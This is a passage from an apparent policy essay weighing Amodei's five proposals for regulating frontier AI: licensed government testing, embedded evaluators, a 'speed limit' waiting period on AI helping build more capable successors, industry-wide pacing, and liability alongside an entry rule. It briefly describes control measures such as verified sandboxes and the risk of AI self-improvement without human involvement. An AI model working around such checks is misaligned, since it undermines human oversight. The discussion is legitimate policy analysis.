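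2. Government agencies, or testers they license, test every frontier model. The government can block its release, or even its training, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build the next.
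5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

None of the five offers lighter duties for a safer design. The second is the natural place to add them, because licensed testers could run the bounding test and the government could enforce the result. Amodei wants a well-defined process for deciding whether to block a model, so that the decisions aren't arbitrary. A published entry rule would help, since developers would know before training what they had to show.

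The waiting period already contains a kind of credit, because it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a model that is no better than the last one wouldn't have to wait. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. A more capable model would have to wait even in a verified sandbox, and should, because the danger comes from using its research, which people would carry out of the sandbox themselves.

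Amodei also argues that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, though he doubts that liability could ensure safety without regulation. Keeping liability would correct a weakness of any entry rule. A developer whose model solves four tasks out of 100 gets the same relief as one whose model solves none, but liability would still give the first developer a financial reason to reduce that number to zero. American reactor owners have less of that incentive because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what they have to pay after an accident.
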